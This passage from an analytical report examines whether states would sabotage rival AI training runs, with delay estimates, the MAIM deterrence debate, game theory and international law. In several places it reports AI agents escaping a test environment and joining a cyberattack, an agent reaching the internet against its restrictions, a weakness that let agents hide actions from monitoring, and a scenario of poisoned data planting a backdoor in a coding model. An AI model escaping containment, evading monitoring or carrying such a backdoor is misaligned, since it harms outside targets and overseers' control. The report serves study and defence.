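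A third party could also cause a conflict between two states that had left each other's AI projects alone. Edwards and colleagues show that this can happen when the victim wrongly blames its rival and the rival then has reason to strike back. The third party might be another government, a group of activists or an AI system acting without orders.

RAND tested how officials might handle the last possibility in four runs of an exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else, and rapid attribution emerged as a key need. Four runs of one scenario cannot predict what a real government would do, and the scenario did not involve sabotage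 of a training run. But officials would face a similar choice after a suspicious failure at an AI company, since a response suited to Chinese sabotage could be useless or dangerous if China was not responsible.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that the United States commit to specific responses to attacks on its AI infrastructure, such as sanctions, through a short public statement and a more detailed secret policy. Baliga and colleagues find that such commitments can strengthen deterrence, but that a government should sometimes commit to retaliating less when the evidence is especially ambiguous. They also find that better attribution can weaken deterrence if a government detects more attacks but cannot tell who made them, or if it insists on near-certainty before it acts. Duplicate calculations and similar checks could have this effect, because they reveal a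 wrong result but not who caused it, though they would still protect the run.

Edwards and colleagues argue that peace would be more stable if both sides were good at attribution, because a country that cannot tell who is attacking it may strike first. By this reasoning, the United States would benefit if Chinese AI developers could also tell a faulty chip from an American attack.

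## How much delay sabotage would buy

A training run that stops for a week does not necessarily finish a week late. The developer may lose more time because it has to repeat work and look for the cause, or less because it can catch up with the help of other computers. The delay to the finished model is roughly:

D = S + L + I − R

D is the delay, S is how long training stops, and L is the time it takes to repeat lost work. I is any further time the developer spends investigating and strengthening its defences before restarting training. R is the time it recovers by moving to other clusters, reallocating chips and improving its methods while it waits.

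### Three cases

In each case below, the run would normally take 90 days. The outage and the loss of the site both begin on day 30. All the inputs are assumptions, including that training speed is proportional to the number of working accelerators.

| Days | A week's outage | A spoiled run, discovered at the end | A site lost for six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time stopped | 7 | 0 | 183 |
| Work lost | 0 | 90 | 0 |
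| Investigating and hardening | 3 | 14 | 0 |
| Time recovered | −5.5 | −26 | −109 |
| Delay to the model | 4.5 | 78 | 74 |

After the outage, the developer restarts from a recent checkpoint, so it loses almost no work. It spends three days checking its systems, then borrows enough accelerators from its researchers to train 10% faster. The remaining 60 days of training take 54.5, so the model is 4.5 days late instead of ten.

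The spoiled run continues without interruption, but the developer has to repeat all of it. The developer takes two weeks to find the fault, then retrains on 40% more accelerators, which shortens the second run to 64 days. The 40% is optimistic because it matches how much the largest AI data centre would grow in three and a half months at its recent pace, and most developers expand more slowly. On the original number of accelerators, the delay would be 104 days, including the two weeks spent finding the fault.

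The third case is the earlier example of a lost site, in which the run resumes elsewhere after two weeks on half as many accelerators. The investigation adds no time because the developer carries it out while the site is out of action. The delay would be 74 days, or 29 if the developer could take enough chips from research and customers to bring the second site up to full strength a month after the run resumed. Without a second site, it would lose the full six months, the low end of Gladstone AI's estimate.

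Even the spoiled run uses up only 43% of a six-month lead. The results depend heavily on how much time the developer can recover, which would be very hard for an outsider to estimate in advance.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI twice stopped some of its training in 2026 to strengthen its security, which gives some evidence of how long investigating and hardening take. In July, thousands of its AI agents broke out of a test environment, and hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on Hugging Face. *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

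The second pause followed a much smaller incident. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot. 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report on a Beijing news site, says that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. OpenAI still paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who said that these models would not run at all until the company had hardened its systems further. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October.

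A breach that OpenAI noticed within minutes stopped its most advanced training for 11 days. OpenAI also began a new run instead of restarting the affected one, losing an undisclosed amount of work. A sabotaged developer might similarly lose more time to its own precautions than to the original fault.

The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI was worried that its own models could attack an outside company again if it restarted too soon. A victim of sabotage would mostly be risking its own money and time, so it might restart sooner in a close race. But if it suspected that the intruder was still inside its systems, it could take much longer.

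Hardening can also cause lasting delays. Deutscher reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses hardware equal to about 20% of the infrastructure that runs the monitored models. If a developer had to divert computing power from training in the same proportion, a 90-day run would take 108 days, and so would every similar run after it. Checks for sabotage could slow training much less, since ByteDance's system for finding faulty chips slowed it by less than 1%.

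Anthropic's pause was longer and did not follow an incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that calls for slower AI development. Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and make the model behave more reliably as its developers intend. Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

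In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead.

### Why six weeks may cost only a few days

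The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, reached a very different figure. In its model, Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The forecasters think this is a slight underestimate.

The effect is so small mainly because Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping its research. Its researchers can keep running experiments, looking for better methods and improving existing models. When pretraining begins in January, they can use what they have learned since November, so the new model starts late but should improve faster. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls such a build-up of unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang".

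Developers could also use the waiting accelerators for post-training, which doesn't depend on a new pretrained model. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic will use the time and computing power this way. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a related problem with a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to limit how well pretrained models may predict text. As he acknowledged, the limit would not account for advances made outside pretraining.

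Amodei and the forecasters are measuring different delays. Amodei's six weeks is how much later Anthropic starts to pretrain one model. The forecasters' two to three days is how much later AI becomes dangerously capable, which depends on the whole research effort. A state would care more about Amodei's figure if it feared one particular model, perhaps because that model would be unusually good at hacking, and more about the forecasters' figure if it feared its rival's long-term progress.

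The same group's model shows larger effects from a restriction on every new AI model. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

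| Interruption | What it postpones | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| A 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| A 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| A 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

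A two-week interruption to every new model sets AI progress back much more than a six-week delay to one run. Even so, Gould and Bostock's delays are only two to three times as long as a single wait, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. To have a similar effect, a saboteur would have to interfere with one generation of models after another.

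Sabotage could set a developer back further than a planned delay of the same length. Anthropic can use its accelerators for other work during a planned six-week delay, but a spoiled run has already used 90 days of computing. At the ratio in the forecasters' model, a 78-day delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by four to six days. A spoiled run would postpone them longer because of the wasted computing, and losing a whole site could also halt many experiments.

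A developer hit by sabotage also can't plan for the delay, and it may have to move people from other work. After security incidents involving its own models, Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams, according to 千龙网. If a sabotaged developer moved its researchers in the same way, it would slow the work that limits the harm from a planned delay. But sabotage could also set a developer back less than Anthropic's pause. A week's outage would hardly affect its research if it made up most of the lost time.

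All of this would make the delay hard for a saboteur to measure, as it was with Stuxnet.

### Destroying most of a country's computing power

Missiles could destroy far more computing power than any covert operation could disable, so the delay from missile strikes is a rough upper limit on the delay from sabotage. In a 2026 model of strikes on American and Chinese data centres and chip factories, the delay was about one to five years. When the strikes came in the last year before superintelligence, it was three years or less in every scenario.

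The model sets the amount of computing needed to train a very advanced AI, then compares when a country would reach that amount with and without an attack. It counts better algorithms as extra computing, since a method that needs half as many calculations is worth as much as twice the chips. The scenarios differ in the size of the attack, whether it includes chip factories, whether it continues, and how the victim uses its surviving chips. China's share of the world's AI computing starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the strikes.

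Destroying 50% to 90% of a country's present computing power has little effect by itself, because the country is about to add so much more. Suppose, for simplicity, that its capacity doubles every year and that an attack destroys 90% of it without slowing new construction. A year later, the country would have 110% of its pre-attack capacity, instead of 200%.

| Time since the attack | Capacity without the attack | Capacity after the attack | How far behind schedule |
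|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1 | 0.1 | About 40 months |
| 1 year | 2 | 1.1 | 10 months |
| 2 years | 4 | 3.1 | 4 months |
| 3 years | 8 | 7.1 | 2 months |

After three years, the country has almost caught up with its original schedule. In the 2026 model, strikes on chip factories have a peak effect nearly ten times as large, because they prevent new chips from being made. They work best early on, when the country has yet to build most of the computing it will need. Combining the two kinds of strike makes the effect fade more slowly but does not raise the peak much. In the most effective scenario, the attacker first destroys 90% of the country's computing and then 90% of whatever it adds each month.

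The victim can recover much of the loss by concentrating its remaining chips. In one scenario, the government gives nine-tenths of the surviving and newly built computing power to the leading company, which uses all of it for research and development. This nearly offsets the effect of a combined strike on data centres and factories. After a weaker attack, the leading company could have more computing power than it would have had without the attack.

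These results assume that the victim wants to keep racing and can pay for it. Private investors and insurers might refuse to back data centres that an enemy was bombing, in which case the government would have to replace their money or accept a longer delay. The model also relies on uncertain forecasts of how fast chips and algorithms will improve.

The model is most useful as an upper limit on the delay from covert sabotage when the attack removes computing power. Disabling one site for six months takes away far less than 90% of a country's capacity, and the developer eventually gets the site back. If a 90% loss causes a delay of a few years at most, a temporary loss of one site should cause a much shorter one.

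The limit is less reliable for sabotage that leaves the chips working. The model doesn't account for experiments that give wrong results or engineers who stop trusting their equipment. A hidden fault in software that researchers used every day could waste months of work without reducing computing capacity. Covert sabotage might also avoid the victim's strongest response, which is for the government to take over its companies' chips. A government has an obvious reason to do that under missile attack, but not when it thinks a training run failed by accident.

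### More than one developer to delay

A state that wants to slow a whole country must delay every company that could take the leader's place. Suppose a country has four frontier developers, and the second, third and fourth are one, two and four months behind the first. The saboteur can spoil a run at any of them and delay that company by 2.6 months, as in the second case above.

| Companies sabotaged | Delay to the country's best model |
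|---|---|
| The leader | 1 month |
| The first two | 2 months |
| The first three | 2.6 months |

Sabotaging only the leader would delay the country by just one month, because the second company would take the lead. The saboteur would have to succeed three times to cause the full 2.6-month delay. If each operation had an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that all three worked would be 12.5%.

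Sabotage operations against different companies probably would not succeed or fail independently. A shared supplier could give a saboteur access to several companies at once, but a warning from one victim could also help the others discover the sabotage. Companies that use different chips, cloud providers and training software would be harder to sabotage together.

A state might still target only the leading company if it feared that company in particular, for example because the company worked closely with the rival's armed forces. Even then, the armed forces could switch to the second-best model. If that model's developer was a few months behind, the state would gain a few months at most.

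### Access that works once

When a developer discovers an operation, the saboteur usually loses its access, because the developer closes that way in and then looks for others. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes new offline environments for training and evaluating its frontier models. An intruder who had relied on an internet connection to OpenAI's training or evaluation environments might have lost it, even though OpenAI was not looking for a foreign saboteur.

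A discovery at one company can also protect the others. BNN Bloomberg reports that OpenAI's tests exposed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had fixed the mistake in February without realising that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI reported the flaw, and anyone who used Brotli could then install the fix. A state that had been saving such a flaw for use against several AI companies could have lost the ability to use it against all of them.

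Hardening does not remove every way in, however, so a saboteur that lost one route might find another. The September incident happened a month after OpenAI announced a series of security improvements. In October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

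Repeated sabotage would have diminishing returns. Suppose the first operation delays a developer by 78 days, each later one has a 50% chance of doing the same, and the first failure ends the campaign. The expected total delay is 156 days, less than six months. The real total might well be lower, because the developer would probably notice the second spoiled run sooner than the first.

### A short delay at a decisive moment

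A saboteur may get only one chance, so it has a reason to wait until even a short delay would be valuable. The clearest example is when AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) predicts that this will happen in 2027 and that superintelligence could follow around early 2028 if nobody slows development.

Suppose that a developer's research doubles in speed once its AI reaches a certain level, and that the leader is due to reach this level six months before its rival. By the time the rival got there, the leader would have made another 12 months' worth of progress at the old speed. Delaying the leader by two months just before it reached the level would reduce this to eight months' worth, so each month of delay would shrink its lead by two months' worth, although it would still be well ahead. If the rival were only one month behind,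 the same delay would let it reach the level first.

An earlier delay could have the same effect only if the developer had not made up the time by the decisive moment. In the strike model, the effects of a one-time loss of computing can fade quickly, so sabotage two years before that moment might achieve almost nothing.

A short delay might also be politically useful, even if it did not let the saboteur catch up. It could keep a new model out of a military crisis that lasted only a few weeks, or give two governments time to agree on limits before either crossed a dangerous threshold.

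The sabotage would be difficult to time. A state would need very good intelligence to know that its rival was about to reach such a threshold, since the developer might recognise it only afterwards. Flawed chips and poisoned data take too long to prepare and spread to be timed to a particular week. The state would have to prepare an intrusion or a disruption of power or cooling in advance and hope that the developer did not find it first. Anthropic has tightened its security before training a more capable model, and if other developers do the same, they may be best protected at just this point.

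## Whether a state blocked from theft would choose sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to attack a nuclear power's leading AI companies even if this gains only a few weeks or months of delay, because they think a state that lets a rival build superintelligence first could lose everything. Their critics mostly doubt that threats of sabotage would keep the peace. Even if the critics are right, a frightened government might still try sabotage.

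### Why sabotage might be the default

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments would feel threatened by a rival building superintelligence whether or not the rival kept control of it. A rival that kept control could develop weapons that nobody else could match, perhaps even ones that made nuclear deterrence useless. If the rival lost control, everyone would be in danger. They conclude that other governments would not wait to find out which would happen. Hendrycks and Khoja add that promises would not help. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

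A government would also have the means to act. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most developers remarkably lax. They say the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Because states would have both motive and means, Hendrycks and colleagues regard MAIM as the default and expect states to start disabling projects that alarm them, with or without a treaty.

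A state that discovered a rival's bid for dominance would have options ranging from espionage to missile strikes. It would start with covert sabotage and escalate only as far as it had to. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives two reasons for escalating step by step. The rival gets a chance to back down, and the attacker, who cannot know beforehand how well a mild measure will work, finds out before trying a harsher one.

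A commenter defending MAIM on Wildeford and Delaney's article wrote that stealing a rival's weights is arguably a maiming attack too, because it also narrows the gap between the two states. A state that could either steal a model or sabotage its training would usually prefer to steal it. Wildeford and Delaney judged in 2025 that China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to. As long as that remains true, theft is a better option than sabotage, even for a frightened government.

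### Red lines, credibility and escalation

Nuclear deterrence depends on an unmistakable event, the launch of missiles. Wildeford and Delaney see no equivalent in AI. Progress comes in small steps, none of which seems worth risking war over, so a government could keep delaying its response until it was too late. People also regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous, and governments would have to abandon that view before MAIM could work. Even then, the victim could deter the sabotage by threatening to retaliate, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

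MIRI checks MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence.

| Condition | MIRI's assessment of MAIM |
|---|---|
| The rival cannot succeed without crossing the red line | Doubtful, because general progress in AI also brings dangerous abilities |
| The threatening state can see when the rival crosses it | Doubtful, because even developers cannot predict what a new model will be able to do |
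| The rival knows where the line is | Doubtful, because nobody has defined it precisely |
| The threatening state is able to act | Partly, because sabotage would probably delay a project but not stop it |
| The threatening state is willing to act | Uncertain for overt attacks, though small early steps could show resolve |
| The threatened cost outweighs the prize | Doubtful, because a delay is a small price for a chance at world dominance |
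| The rival weighs costs and benefits | Uncertain, because fear could make leaders either cautious or reckless |

MIRI also finds the argument circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections of each other's projects. But a state's threat to punish violations means little if it cannot detect them, and it would need the inspections to do so. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that states would struggle to observe each other's progress reliably.

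Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates objections he first made with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence before the other attacked could then prevent the attack. Both would watch each other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. *Against racing to AGI* suggests, for example, that if one state started hiding its AI projects, the other might wrongly conclude that a particular data centre was training the most advanced system yet.

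Rehman and his colleagues also doubted that a credible threat of sabotage would persuade a rival to halt its programme. A state that halts to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would have lost to the sabotage, so it might as well continue.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer most of these objections. They propose a red line at fully automated AI research, in which a huge number of AIs design their successors without people. Most projections, they say, allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They accept that poor information could cause a premature attack, but blame the race. They argue that frightened states would attack with or without a theory of deterrence, and that agreed steps and regular talks would make this less likely. They also argue that a rival that refused to stop would still have to divert money from research to protection,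 and its refusal would reveal its intentions.

The objections are strongest against missile strikes. A saboteur who plants a fault in one training run does not need to hit hundreds of targets, and a government that sabotages a run because of bad intelligence has not necessarily started a war. But the reply also works less well for covert sabotage, since a rival that mistakes sabotage for an accident receives no warning. The critics make a good case that covert sabotage would be a weak threat, but they do not show that states would refrain from it.

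In MIRI's experience with two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players acting as the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides slowed down but kept going. The players didn't face the consequences that real governments would, so this is weak evidence of what governments would do.

### Sabotage as a game

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Economic growth would be highest if both countries cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other.

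The payoffs below are invented, but they form a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell gives the American payoff first and the Chinese second.

| | China refrains | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **The United States sabotages** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China refrains, the United States gets 5 by sabotaging and only 3 by refraining. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by refraining. The United States therefore does better by sabotaging whatever China does, and China faces the same incentives. So both sabotage and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both refrained.

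Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can make cooperation worthwhile, because a country that sabotages today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. Suppose that a victim who discovers sabotage answers with sabotage in every later round, and never blames its rival by mistake. With the payoffs above, refraining then pays if:

d ≥ 1 / (1 + q)

If the victim always recognises the sabotage and knows who did it, a 50% chance that the race continues for another round is enough to make both countries refrain. If the victim finds out only a quarter of the time, the chance of another round has to be at least 80%.

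In Root's models, repetition makes competition and instability worse. The formula suggests this could happen because covert sabotage is hard to trace, which keeps q low, and because one side might soon win the race outright, which keeps d low. Competition and instability also worsen when Root adds "wonder weapons" that arrive with an AI breakthrough, or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation appear when Root adds dangers that accumulate, such as misuse of AI, its spread to more actors, or AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

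The result depends on how much a lone saboteur gains. If short delays and the risk of retaliation reduced the 5 in the table to 2, each country would prefer to refrain as long as the other did. It would then sabotage only out of distrust, which is called a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is itself a trust dilemma, because racing raises the risk of war and of losing control of the AI. They analyze the decision to race, but the same reasoning applies to sabotage. Mutual sabotage is the only equilibrium if a lone saboteur gains a lot, but the estimates of how much delay sabotage causes make such a large gain doubtful.

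### When leaders would attack to stop a rival

A second line of formal work asks what would make a government use force. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine how the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, might lead to war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four things they think matter most:

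- how far and how fast leaders expect the balance of power to shift
- how well different kinds of attack would work
- what those attacks would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

The danger of war is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also think the first state to build it will stay ahead. Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state's.

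A state that wants to steal a rival's model is usually behind, and this finding suggests that the leader would be more tempted to attack. If the United States reached AGI first, for example, it might be more tempted to disable a Chinese project than China had been to disable the American one. But Burdette and Demelash studied preventive attack. Covert sabotage tends to achieve less, but it is also less risky and expensive, so a worried follower might try it well before it considered war.

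The choice depends heavily on what leaders believe about AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another set of RAND exercises, in which participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive American response. That belief may not be common in governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. It is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless.

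The follower may also have less to fear than MAIM assumes. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or build a perfect defence against them. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep key systems off networks, and the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. If Fearon is right, a state with nuclear weapons could survive losing the AI race and would lose its strongest motive for sabotaging the winner. In the same collection, Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a state that wrongly fears being disarmed could still attack.

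### Defences that stop theft but not sabotage

The defences that stop a government from stealing a model may also stop it from sabotaging the training run. To protect against tampering, Banerjee and Aarne recommend access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes to catch disloyal employees, all of which a developer worried about theft would also want. Other defences against theft do little to prevent sabotage.

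| Defence against theft | Sabotage it also hinders | Sabotage it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Strict access control | Intrusion and changes to private training data | Poisoned public data, power cuts, flawed hardware |
| Insider screening | Faults that employees plant | Anything that needs no employee |
| Isolated training network | Remote intrusion | Flawed equipment or data that the developer brings in itself |
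| Limits on outgoing data | Very little | All four routes |
| Encryption of stored weights | Some tampering with saved models | Faults in the training process |

A developer that relied mainly on limiting outgoing data could be well protected from theft but badly exposed to sabotage, because a saboteur only has to get a small change in. If it also controlled access, screened its staff and isolated its network, theft and sabotage would both be much harder.

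Security at the cluster, however strong, does not protect the public web, the electricity grid or the factories that make the hardware, so a state that could not break in could still attack through these. But poisoned web pages would hardly slow a frontier developer, tampering with a chip's design takes years, and lasting damage to a public grid is difficult to deny. Sabotage by these routes is therefore not as good an option for a state as the theft it was blocked from.

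Access control also helps protect training data that comes from outside the cluster. Banerjee and Aarne begin with an imagined Chinese operation in 2028, in which operatives steal engineers' passwords and study the company's data filters from the inside. They then flood public code repositories with poisoned material that will get through those filters. Anyone can post to a public repository, but without the stolen passwords the operatives would have had to guess what the filters let through. The poisoned material plants a backdoor in the company's coding model, which then writes subtle security flaws into American software for nine months before anyone finds out. The operatives do not try to delay the company, and a state with that much access might well prefer a working model that served its purposes to a late one.

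Theorists disagree about how much to harden AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect them so heavily that a rival sees it as a drastic escalation. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and duplicate its AI infrastructure so that nobody can expect an attack to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning or slowing the race. Mazarr's advice is much easier for an individual developer to follow, because a developer must keep out thieves and criminals whatever its government thinks about deterrence, and most of the measures that do so will also frustrate saboteurs.

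### What a saboteur gives up

An intruder in a rival's cluster can read files as well as damage them, but an attack may reveal the intrusion and end that access. Military planners weigh this tradeoff as intelligence gain and loss. A state that is behind in AI could lose a lot of valuable intelligence by attacking.

Suppose a state breaks into a rival developer's network and reads secrets that save its own developers two weeks of research every three months. If it instead used the intrusion to sabotage a training run, it might delay the rival by 78 days, which is an expected delay of 39 days if the chance of success is 50%. Spying would save the state's developers that much time in a little over eight months, and would also improve the state's own models, which sabotage cannot do. Volt Typhoon kept its access to American infrastructure for at least five years, so staying hidden for eight months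 is plausible, although an AI developer may watch its network more closely than a small utility does.

By these numbers, sabotage makes sense only if the access is about to end anyway, or if the rival is about to finish a model the state cannot tolerate. In the second case, the state would also lose sight of its rival when it most needed to watch. It would not know whether the sabotage had worked or whether the rival had moved the run elsewhere.

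Delaying a rival's model would also slow the saboteur's own developers if they were learning from that model's outputs, as Denain and Wu describe. If the victim suspects a foreign government, it may try to stop that country's companies from using its models. Copying outputs gives a follower less than the weights would, but it is much safer than sabotage and remains possible when the weights are well guarded. A state blocked from theft would probably copy more outputs before it tried to sabotage a training run.

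The victim could also respond through trade. Chinese developers still depend heavily on American chips, whether they buy them legally or through smugglers, and the United States could answer sabotage by tightening its export controls. But the more chips the United States already withholds, the less China has to lose by provoking it. Tighter controls could also hurt the United States, because China could respond by restricting exports of materials and equipment that American data centres need.

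### What states seem to intend

The evidence that governments plan to sabotage training runs is weak. In April 2025, MIRI asked why, apart from export controls, there were still no visible threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Banerjee and Aarne's historical examples of state sabotage are Stuxnet and Triton, malware that attacked industrial control systems, and neither involved training a model. Harris and Harris say they learned of an attempt to disable a component of an AI data centre, but they do not identify the attacker. However, a lack of public reports is poor evidence that no sabotage has happened, since fast16 stayed out of public view for two decades.

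Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking in terms of MAIM. American officials and AI executives assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead. According to most reports, Chinese experts did not expect a sudden strategic defeat and saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and over many steps, so neither side would have an obvious moment to attack, though he allows that a single dramatic breakthrough could change this.

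Hendrycks and Khoja reply to such doubts that intelligence agencies and cyber commands do not need a political decision to begin spying on a rival's AI projects and preparing to disrupt them, because this is part of their job even when little is at stake. This is plausible, and it fits Volt Typhoon, which prepared for disruption but caused none. If so, however, finding Chinese malware in an American training cluster would not show that China had decided to use it.

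Banerjee and Aarne think state sabotage of AI models is unlikely at present, but if AI became central to weapons, they would expect states to attack it as they have attacked nuclear programmes. Before they wrote, the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts had already risen from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. But much of this work involves analysis, logistics and planning, and a military that uses AI for these tasks does not necessarily depend on it to build weapons.

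Governments could also try to make sabotage less attractive. Mueller suggests rewards for restraint, such as agreements to share technology, alongside stronger defences and threats of retaliation. He thinks retaliation is the hardest of these to make credible against covert attacks. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, though he admits they trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

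### What international law says

The United Nations Charter prohibits states from using force against each other, but covert sabotage of a training run would often not count as force. Lawyers usually ask whether a cyber operation has effects like those of a physical attack. The Tallinn Manual, an influential but non-binding study of cyber operations by international legal experts, treats operations that injure people or destroy objects as uses of force. Some of the experts thought Stuxnet had done enough damage to count as an armed attack, which would have entitled Iran to use force in self-defence. Destroying transformers or accelerators might meet the same standard. Wasting 90 days of computation probably would not, because it would cause a large financial loss but no physical damage.

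Sabotage below this threshold can still be illegal. States may not coerce one another in matters that each is free to decide for itself. The International Court of Justice applied this rule against the United States in 1986 for supporting rebels in Nicaragua. Sabotage meant to force a government to limit its AI programme could also break the rule. Whether it would is less clear if the victim never learns of the sabotage, because the victim is then under no pressure to change its policy.

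Governments also disagree about whether an intrusion that coerces nobody can violate a country's sovereignty. France said in 2019 that a state's cyberattack on French systems violates its sovereignty. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that international law has no separate rule against violating sovereignty through cyber operations. International law has no general ban on spying, so a state that copies a model's weights may have a stronger legal defense than one that corrupts them.

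A victim of illegal sabotage may respond with countermeasures, which are proportionate acts short of force that would otherwise be illegal, such as disrupting the responsible state's computers until the sabotage stops. But a victim that retaliates against the wrong state breaks the law itself, so a saboteur that leaves little evidence gains some legal protection as well as political cover.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. A state caught sabotaging a rival's training run would struggle to justify it that way under existing law. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and many governments extend this to an imminent attack, but training a model is neither. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change once governments understand the danger, and note that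 mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.
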